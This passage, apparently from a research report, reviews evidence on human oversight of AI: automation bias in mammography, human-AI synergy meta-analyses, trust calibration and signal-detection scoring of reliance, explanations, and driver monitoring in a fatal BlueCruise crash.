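To put real numbers into the model, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues needed many cases that the software got wrong (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). They chose mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, so that the software had missed 20 of the 30. Twenty readers examined the films with the software's output and missed a surprising number of cancers. To find out whether the cancers were simply hard to detect, the researchers showed the same films to 19 other readers without the output.

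| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the software | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The difficulty of the cancers only partly explains the readers' failures. For the 20 cancers the software missed, readers failed in 43% of decisions without it and 61% with it. Testing readers without the software, even on these same cases, would therefore have underestimated their miss rate with it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took an unmarked film as a sign that the patient was healthy. This would be reasonable with software that marks most healthy films, but it makes readers worse at catching the cancers the software misses.

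The researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups. Readers with the software also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, so they may have been less skilled. That gap was 9 points and not statistically significant, while the gap for unmarked cancers was 25 points. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but excluding them did not remove the difference.

Some readers did not notice that the software had become less reliable. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about 30% in an earlier trial in which the same readers had used it. Of the ten readers who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before.

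That earlier trial had found no significant effect of the software on readers' accuracy. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed its data and found opposite effects that the average had hidden. Fifty readers had each examined 180 mammograms, including 60 cancers, with and without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues scored each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it without the software, and each reader by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients recalled.

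With the software, the 44 lower-scoring readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six best readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7).

The loss is large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, and one group contains only six people. They also identified the best readers by their scores without the software, and readers who score highly once tend to score lower the next time, with or without the software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence because readers' overall scores did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they found, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08).

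A more secure finding is that the software and the readers struggled with the same cancers. The software marked 82% of the easier cancers and 27% of the difficult ones. Without it, the 44 readers recalled 90% and 29%. With these rates, a reader and the software working separately would both miss about 14% of the cancers in the trial, while independence would predict 8%. (The paper's counts of marked cancers differ slightly, from 41 to 45, but on either count the joint rate exceeds the independent one.)

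As in the mammography study, Shi and colleagues found that people who had seen a current AI model's work were less likely to be right where the model was wrong. Groups without help were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, but this fell to 20.6% when people chose from three candidate answers that Sonnet had supplied. When Gemini instead helped by breaking the question into smaller parts, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but the share of Gemini's errors that people corrected fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison does not prove that the help caused the change.

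Clinical research suggests that operators should not always decide before they see the AI's output. Liu and colleagues combined 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Their abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, reports more benefit when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. An independent first judgement preserves diversity, but it does not help if the clinician then fails to revise it when the AI is right.

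### Does the pair beat its better member?

Researchers judge the combined system by two standards. Augmentation means it performs better than the person alone, and synergy means it performs better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The best-known comparison, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

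On average, the human-AI pairs did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pairs outperformed both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the person reduced performance (g = −0.54). Pairs also did worse than the better of the two on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something showed a small gain that was not statistically significant.

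The loss is unsurprising, because a more accurate AI leaves the person fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overrule by mistake. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a further reason, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to believe the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for two tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

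Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. For a successor study, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern was the same, with augmentation of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure uses only 171 of those results, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

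Human-AI pairs did better in the 2026 data when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is an association across studies, and other features of the studies might explain it. A causal link is plausible, though, because a person who does only the parts that people do better has fewer chances to worsen the AI's work. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance.

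Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people received feedback and explanations from the AI, synergy tended to be positive (g = 0.30), though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. When they received explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative (g = −0.31).

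No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the difference could have other causes. If Berger and colleagues are right, the benefit would depend on the job, because a controller sees within minutes whether a landing sequence worked, while a radiologist who misses a cancer may not find out for years, if at all.

Whether people can converse with the AI may also affect the result. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two language models. People improved by 16 points with the weaker model and 24 with the stronger, including on questions the model could not answer alone. Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply.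 In that experiment, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

An operator who can question the AI may therefore be a better check than one who can only accept or reject its output. But the two datasets involved different tasks and people, and the language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are now old.

### Why keep an operator who lowers the average?

A hospital or airline may have good reason to keep a human-AI team that does not outperform its better member. Sometimes the law or professional rules require a person to decide, so the team only needs to outperform the person alone, which is called augmentation. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports that clinicians detected 83% of fractures without AI and 88% with it, while AI alone detected 89%. The one-point difference between AI alone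 and clinicians with AI means little, because only three studies tested clinicians with AI and the three figures come from different sets of studies. A hospital that must have a clinician read the scan would still have reason to provide the AI.

A second reason is that some errors do more harm than others. Vaccaro and colleagues noted in 2024 that including a person may be worthwhile even when the AI is more accurate, if the person prevents rare but very harmful errors. In the worked example with the AI that errs in 0.5% of cases, the operator catches errors in 0.25% of cases and adds errors in 0.995%. The check therefore reduces total harm if the errors it catches are, on average, more than about four times as harmful as those it adds. A controller who delays ten aircraft by a few minutes each but stops one from running short of fuel clearly reduces total harm.

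The operator may also handle conditions that the AI's developers did not foresee. The AI's measured error rate and the pair's average score provide little evidence about performance in those conditions.

However, the argument works only if operators catch the costly errors, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the mammography data, the best readers lost most on the difficult cancers, where a second opinion would have been most valuable. In Shi and colleagues' study, people without help recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, while those with help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the type of help. Help did make people better at approving safe plans. Few researchers measure the outcomes needed to resolve the question. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from combining clinicians and AI, but usually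 measured short-term task performance instead of patient outcomes.

### Three grades of effective oversight

Anyone making a safety argument has to state what they expect of the operator, because a human check can meet one standard and fail another. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can be effective. The table lists their three grades, to which this report adds the evidence each would need.

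| Grade | What the operator does | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence | Whether operators regain safe control in the time available |
| Error detection | Recognises inadequate output and decides whether to override it | The miss rate, measured with the AI in use on cases it gets wrong |
| Synergy | Corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, until the pair outperforms either alone | The miss rate and spoil rate, with results for the person alone and the AI alone on the same cases |

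In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment on error detection, readers recovered from the software's omissions less often than their unaided performance would suggest. The two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues address synergy, and on average their results are evidence against it. None of these experiments tests handover, because the participants had a case in front of them and time to consider it. A reader's ability to recognise a wrong mark on a film under those conditions doesn't show that a driver can take the wheel within five seconds.

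Augmentation is the most common positive finding, but by itself it supports none of the three grades. A developer can cite it as a reason to give the operator an AI, but not as evidence that the operator will catch the AI's errors, because the whole gain could come from cases where the AI was right and the operator followed it.

Operators' error detection is also hard to measure when the AI rarely errs. An AI that errs in 0.5% of cases will make about five errors in 1,000 test cases. If the operator catches three of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Researchers can add more errors, as Alberdi and colleagues did, but operators who notice the higher error rate may become more careful than they would be in real operations.

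Gaube and colleagues also list what an operator needs in order to monitor and intervene, which an assessor can use to look for the causes of a high miss rate. The relevant information must be available, and the operator must notice it, interpret it correctly, have the authority and skill to act, and have a feasible intervention at that moment. If each of these five conditions is met 90% of the time when the previous ones are met, the operator stops only 59% of the AI's errors. For the landing-sequence assistant, better training might help a controller interpret a bad recommendation, but it would not help if the display left out the aircraft's fuel state or if the controller noticed the problem after the gap in the traffic had closed.

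## How is an operator's trust measured and calibrated?

An operator who accepted every correct output from an AI and rejected every incorrect one would catch all of its errors and add none. Designers try to bring operators closer to this ideal by calibrating their trust, expecting that people who know how reliable an AI is will rely on it at the right times. This works only if operators' reliance on the AI depends on how much they trust it, so researchers need to measure trust and reliance separately.

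### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The standard account is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. In their model, an operator's beliefs about the automation shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation. Operators who intend to rely on it may still not do so, for example because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

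Lee and See use four terms for how well trust fits the automation:

- Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the automation can do. Trust above that level can lead to misuse, and trust below it to disuse.
- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.
- Functional specificity is the extent to which an operator trusts particular functions or modes differently, instead of giving the whole system one level of trust.
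- Temporal specificity is the extent to which trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, including those that a change in the situation brings about.

Suppose the landing-sequence assistant is right 98% of the time in ordinary traffic and 70% of the time during a surge of diverted flights, and that a tenth of its recommendations come during surges. It is then right about 95% of the time overall. A controller who always expects 95% is well calibrated on average, but overestimates the assistant's accuracy by 25 percentage points during a surge, when a mistake is hardest to correct.

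Operators can base their trust on the automation's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) or its purpose (why its designers built it). Lee and See argue that trust based on only one of these is fragile. For example, a controller who knows only the assistant's past performance cannot predict how it will behave in new conditions. Knowing that it receives no wind forecasts would let the controller expect trouble on a windy day.

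*Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK air traffic control, found that controllers work safely with tools that are not always dependable. The controllers know when they can trust each tool and have workarounds for its weak points. They may find this harder with an AI whose developers retrain it, because each new version could fail in different situations.

### What each measure misses

Questionnaires measure the attitude of trust directly. One of the most widely used is the Jian scale, which Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system, such as whether it is reliable or deceptive, from 1 to 7. Scores can show that one group trusts a system more than another group does, but not whether either group is well calibrated, because an average of 5.5 does not correspond to any particular error rate. Operators usually answer after the task,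 so the scale misses changes in trust during it, and asking more often would interrupt the work.

Scores on questionnaires about general attitudes can even predict the opposite of how operators behave. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may also be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

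Even trust in the specific AI may be a poor predictor of reliance. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists judged 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each image from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could then revise their own. The researchers said that the AI was about 80% accurate, and made it wrong on five of the 24 images.

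They measured reliance as weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the original gap. A dermatologist who starts at 30, sees advice of 80 and moves to 40 has closed 10 points of a 50-point gap, a weight of 0.2. Trust, measured with a five-item questionnaire, explained only 5.8% of the variation in reliance. (The paper gives figures of 24.1% and 21% for how well trust explained whether people relied on the right party, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%.)

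Researchers can also ask operators how confident they are in each answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection* describes dental students, general dentists and dental radiologists looking for early tooth decay with and without AI. With AI, they were more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Students' and general dentists' confidence became a less reliable sign of whether they were right, while radiologists kept a larger gap between their confidence in right and wrong answers.

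Behaviour is closer to what matters for safety, but it does not reveal why the operator acted. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) criticises researchers for treating calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as different concepts but measuring both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often people follow the AI. An overloaded controller who accepts a doubtful recommendation would count as trusting it by that measure.

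Another limit of counting acceptances is that researchers cannot infer reliance when the person and the AI agree from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the dermatologist and the AI were both right or both wrong at the outset in 64% of cases, and those cases provide little evidence of who relied on whom.

Whether operators check a system's recommendations is a more direct sign of reliance than whether they agree with them. A simulator can record whether a controller opens the fuel data before accepting a proposed sequence, and how long the controller spends on the data. However, it cannot record a check made from memory or show whether the controller understood the data.

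Eye tracking adds detail, as in the mammography study where radiologists looked less at images that the AI had wrongly cleared. But people can look at evidence without taking it in. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) mentions heart-rate variability and brain activity as further measures of trust. Researchers can record these continuously without interrupting the operator, but workload and stress affect them too. A controller's heart rate may change because of the traffic rather than the AI.

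Each measure misses something, so a convincing study would combine several, but few in medicine do. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured clinicians' attitudes, decisions and performance together. Clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of the 57 studies that *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* considered on this point, and in three of those 11, clinicians still over-relied on the AI or showed a related bias.

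### Scoring reliance

Suppose an AI gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 90 are right. The operator accepts 85 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (90) | 85 | 5 |
| Wrong advice (10) | 8 | 2 |

If rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right outcome and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, the operator scores 85 + 2 = 87, below the AI's 90. The real score could be lower, because a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

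The operator accepted 94% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, so the decision to accept depended only weakly on whether the advice was right. The operator's reliance would seem about right from the overall figures alone, because the operator accepted 93% of the advice and 90% of the advice was right.

### Willingness to accept and ability to tell

Signal detection theory separates two reasons an operator may score poorly. The operator may be too willing or too reluctant to accept advice, or may be unable to tell right advice from wrong. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight.

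In the theory, each piece of advice gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right advice seems sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, so some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. The operator accepts whatever seems sounder than a certain threshold. Two numbers describe the result:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

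Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong, and is zero if they accept both equally often. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, which is negative when the operator leans towards accepting advice and positive when they lean towards rejecting it.

For the operator in the example, d′ is 1.59 − 0.84, or about 0.75, and c is about −1.22. An operator with that d′ would pick the right advice about 70% of the time when shown one right and one wrong piece side by side.

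Suppose a manager tells this operator to trust the AI less. The warning contains no information about which advice is wrong, so it can move the threshold but leaves d′ at 0.75. If the threshold becomes neutral (c = 0), the operator rejects six or seven of the ten wrong pieces of advice instead of two, but also rejects about 32 of the right ones instead of five. The score falls from 87 to about 65. The change would reduce total harm only if accepting a wrong piece of advice were more than about six times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

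If the operator's d′ instead rose to 2 and the threshold stayed at −1.22, the operator would accept about 89 of the right pieces of advice and six of the wrong ones. The score would rise to about 93, higher than the AI's. To reduce both kinds of mistake, a calibration method therefore has to help operators distinguish right from wrong advice.

Ordinary performance measures can miss poorly calibrated trust. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that accuracy and agreement with the AI do not reveal whether an interface has shifted the operator's decision threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test which scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion. It proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and also scoring how often people change them.

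A reliable estimate of d′ requires many pieces of wrong advice. If the operator in the example had accepted seven of the ten wrong pieces of advice instead of eight, d′ would have been 1.07, and if the operator had accepted nine, it would have been 0.31. One decision would have changed the conclusion from moderate ability to tell right advice from wrong to very little.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. Four datasets covered skin cancer or colonoscopy, and the others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its advice in 34% of cases where the AI was right and kept their own answer in 80% of cases where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so people were poor at telling right advice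 from wrong and reluctant to change their minds. The operator in the example instead tends to accept the AI's advice, partly because the example also counts advice that the operator agreed with from the start.

In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists adopted advice that contradicted them in 10% of cases where the advice was right (139 of 1,384) and 14% where it was wrong (82 of 569). On these figures, they could not tell right advice from wrong. The scoring probably exaggerates the problem, because it counted the middle of the scale as wrong. A right answer became wrong as soon as it moved into the middle, while a clearly wrong answer had to cross the whole middle to become right. Measured by weight of advice, the dermatologists moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice.

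### Displayed confidence and prompts to check

An AI can help operators tell right advice from wrong by showing how confident it is in each answer. The display is useful only if the confidence is accurate and differs between right and wrong answers. An AI that is right 90% of the time and always shows 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its display does not help operators identify the wrong answers.

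Suppose instead that the AI shows 95% confidence for 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 70% for the other 20, of which 14 are right. It is still right 90 times in 100. An operator who checks only the 20 low-confidence answers will see six of the ten errors, compared with an average of two in 20 answers chosen at random. The other four errors go unchecked.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can matter as much as its accuracy. In some conditions, people do better with a less accurate AI whose confidence is more informative. Küper and colleagues varied the AI's confidence at random, so the display could not have shown the dermatologists in their study which five answers were wrong.

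Evidence from experiments is mixed. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites one experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence improved the calibration of trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions, and another in which people did better when the AI overstated its confidence. The overstatement may have helped because people were rejecting too much good advice, but it would harm the operator in the example, who already accepts most of the wrong advice.

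*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of earlier experiments, reports that hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without making their decisions more accurate. In signal detection terms, hedging raised their threshold for accepting an answer. In another experiment in the review, the AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance more than its stated confidence did. An accurate confidence display may therefore have little influence on an operator who has just watched the AI fail.

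A prompt to check is meant to change what the operator does instead of what the operator believes. The word "Verify" had no effect in Skitka's experiment, perhaps because it appeared with every instruction and so never singled out the wrong ones. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used traffic-light ratings from three other language models, and these ratings did vary by case.

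The 7.6-point gain in that trial came from showing the ratings together with the assistant's general accuracy, so their effects cannot be separated. The accuracy figure is the same for every answer, so only the case-by-case ratings could have helped physicians identify which answers to doubt. The average score also combines cases with and without errors, so it does not show how much of the gain came from catching errors.

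This method requires three more model assessments for each answer, plus the operator's time on the flagged cases. A controller who needed 40 seconds for each check would spend more than 13 minutes on the 20 low-confidence answers in the example. The other models can also miss the AI's errors, since models tend to make the same mistakes, and a green light on a wrong answer could discourage a check that the operator would otherwise have made.

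### Do explanations help operators spot errors?

An explanation can help an operator tell right advice from wrong if it exposes a flaw, such as a diagnosis based on a pen mark. It can also make the advice more persuasive, whether the advice is right or wrong. Researchers have found both effects.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports an experiment in which the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) rose from 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone to 82.7% when explanations were added. The gain was statistically significant but uneven, as 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, which concerns radiology reports, some people who had been wrong switched to the right answer after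 seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider.

The clearest counterevidence is a study that Orson Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people used a dermatology AI that explained its answers in plain language. The explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If those are percentage points, explanations would raise laypeople's average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time.

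The physicians in that study maintained their accuracy when the AI was wrong, but medical students deferred to its errors more than experienced doctors did. Xu interprets this to mean that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people treat it as part of the evidence.

Other results with professionals show that explanations have little effect in either direction. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, then with an explanation too. The explanation did not significantly change their trust or reliance, but their confidence rose, possibly because they were doing the task for the third time. Berger and colleagues examined 16 sets of conditions in which an AI explained its advice, and found no consistent change in people's ability to tell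 right advice from wrong or in their willingness to accept it.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all explanations as one method. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which explanations that showed where and why the AI might fail improved reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that explanations work better in simple, well-structured tasks. In complex tasks, especially under time pressure, they can lead operators to look only for evidence that fits the AI's answer. The apparent citations in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology experiment may have had this effect, because physicians who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually dropped their own answer.

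The evidence supports using explanations when a trained operator has the time and independent information to check them, but not treating them as a safeguard in themselves. Doing so is riskiest with the least experienced operators, even though they may seem to need explanations most.

Aviation has less evidence, although EASA already sets objectives for explainability. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed controllers two types of AI agent handling simulated traffic. The controllers found the techniques for revealing the agents' decisions helpful "to some extent" and considered such information essential for trust. These findings are preliminary and cover controllers' opinions of the techniques, not whether the techniques would help them catch more of the agents' errors.

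Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, cite two experiments that gave operators the AI's plans, then added its reasoning, then its predictions and uncertainty. More information did not necessarily lead to better results. They warn that too much information can overwhelm the operator. Reading an explanation also leaves a controller less time to watch the radar.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

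Operators who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, which should make them less likely to adopt the AI's errors. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians and laypeople who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more.

However, operators who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice may stick to their errors. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists always judged first and then adopted only 10% of the correct advice that contradicted them. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes a similar pattern among people comparing photographs of faces. Those who judged first were confident when they rejected wrong advice, but when they switched to a correct answer they were no more confident than when they made mistakes. Showing the advice later or only on request was not significantly better overall than showing it with the photographs.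 Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together. Judging first seems mainly to make people more reluctant to accept advice.

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and the AI judge each case independently and that, if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Using recorded decisions from their ten datasets, they calculated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The method would need a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases, depending on the task.

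When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving the AI's advice to one person. The second person sided with the AI's wrong answer about half the time, probably because the cases an AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. The overall gain came from the much larger number of cases where the AI was right.

The calculation also assumed that the second person would judge the case like any other, but a real tie-breaker would know there had been a disagreement and might take more care. A hospital could use this procedure for scans that can wait an hour, but a controller with an aircraft on final approach would not have time for it.

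### Training that includes AI failures

Training can teach operators where an AI fails, which would give them the specific trust that Lee and See describe. General instruction does not seem to be enough. The physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had 20 hours of it and still did worse with flawed advice than with error-free advice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of training overseers as inconsistent.

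In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey reported an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated process plant with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although the training did not remove complacency completely. The experiment was small and did not involve a modern AI system. It also did not show how long the effect would last in a job where the aid almost never fails.

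Training operators to calibrate their trust mainly requires simulator time. Trainers also have to add failures, because a reliable AI produces too few for operators to learn from. This can lead operators to expect far more failures than they will meet at work, which may make them reject good advice. Trainers can reduce this problem by telling operators the real error rate and by choosing failures that share a recognisable cause, such as unusual traffic. Operators can then learn to doubt the AI in those conditions rather than in general.

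### Repairing trust after an error

After an error, an operator may stop using an AI that is still reliable in most conditions. Designers can try to repair trust by explaining the error, correcting its cause or letting the operator see the system work again. How much trust they should restore depends on what went wrong. Trust should recover if a sensor failed and engineers have replaced it, but if the error revealed that the AI performs poorly in heavy rain, trust should stay low in those conditions.

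*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) measured trust repeatedly during simulated automated drives. Trust rose over the first interactions, dropped after a malfunction and then recovered as the vehicle drove on without errors. In the second of the paper's two experiments, trust did not drop among people who had been told about the system's limits beforehand. This briefing took time only before the drive, when the driver had no other task.

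The recovery shows that trust can return, but not that it should, because the participants would have seen the same few minutes of faultless driving whether or not the fault could happen again. To be 95% confident that an AI errs in fewer than 1% of cases, an operator would need to see about 300 correct outputs in a row, assuming the cases are independent and typical of the work. People seem to regain trust on much less evidence, so a developer who has repaired a system needs test results to justify asking operators to trust it again.

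### When an operator doubts the AI but cannot act

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not show that an operator can prevent harm, because the operator also needs the means to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation can create an illusion of human control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

An operator may doubt a recommendation but lack the time to check it. Suppose the controller in the confidence example knows exactly which 20 recommendations deserve a check but has only ten minutes to check them. At 40 seconds each, the controller can check 15 and will encounter, on average, four or five of the six errors among the 20. Distrust can also make the time shortage worse. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues note that operators who trust an AI too little have to check its work on top of doing their own.

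A controller who checks the advice may still find an error too late, for instance after the first aircraft have turned towards the runway. The controller's trust would still be well calibrated, and the controller might also score highly at telling right advice from wrong. To support a claim that the controller protects the aircraft, an assessor would also have to measure how long the controller takes to get from first doubting the advice to reaching a safe alternative, in the traffic the controller will face.

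## How are interaction failures detected during operation?

Unlike in pre-service testing, nobody knows during operation which of the AI's outputs are wrong, so a monitor has to look for indirect signs that the operator and the AI are failing together. It can track the operator's state, the AI's competence in the current situation, and how the two interact.

| What to watch | Typical signals | How the signals mislead |
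|---|---|---|
| Operator's state | Gaze, head position, eyelids, hands on the controls | Eyes can point at the road while the mind is elsewhere |
| AI's competence | Confidence, agreement between sensors, distance from the operational design domain | The AI can be confidently wrong, or fail to register that visibility has dropped |
| Exchange | Acceptance patterns, response times, overrides, disagreements | A good AI and an inattentive operator can produce the same pattern |

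With the landing-sequence assistant, a monitor might detect that the controller has not looked at the fuel data, that traffic is heavier than in the AI's training data, and that the controller accepted a recommendation after one second when it takes eight seconds to read. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a warning.

Gaube and colleagues describe an overseer who gathers such cues until the evidence warrants an intervention. A cue is useful only if it arrives long enough before the failure for someone to act. Cues about the AI's own competence are often the hardest to obtain, because the degraded sensors may be the ones needed to detect the problem. In March 2026, for example, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, escalated an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over concerns that Full Self-Driving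 may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*).

### From a warning to a safe stop

Most driver monitoring systems respond in steps. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes these steps in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. The car's BlueCruise system steers and controls speed. On approved motorways, the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head.

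1. When the driver has looked away from the road for five seconds without a break, the car shows a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the message comes first and the chime follows three seconds later.
2. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning the driver can feel.
3. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 miles per hour, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane markings.

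Each step needs stronger evidence than the one before, because a needless chime only annoys the driver, whereas stopping in a motorway lane endangers everyone behind the car. Ford used the time since the driver looked away as evidence, and a 0.2-second look at the road was normally enough to restart the timer. The steps therefore suit a driver who looks away continuously, but repeated brief glances at the road keep the system from moving past the start of the sequence.

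### The BlueCruise crashes

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E steered by BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 miles per hour. The Honda's driver died. It was night, but the road was lit and straight, and the Ford's driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Shortly before the crash, another motorist had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away.

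The car had warned the driver 29 and 8 seconds before the crash to look at the road. At the second warning, the car was still about 270 metres from the Honda. In the last five seconds the driver looked at the central screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between and after these glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitor classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

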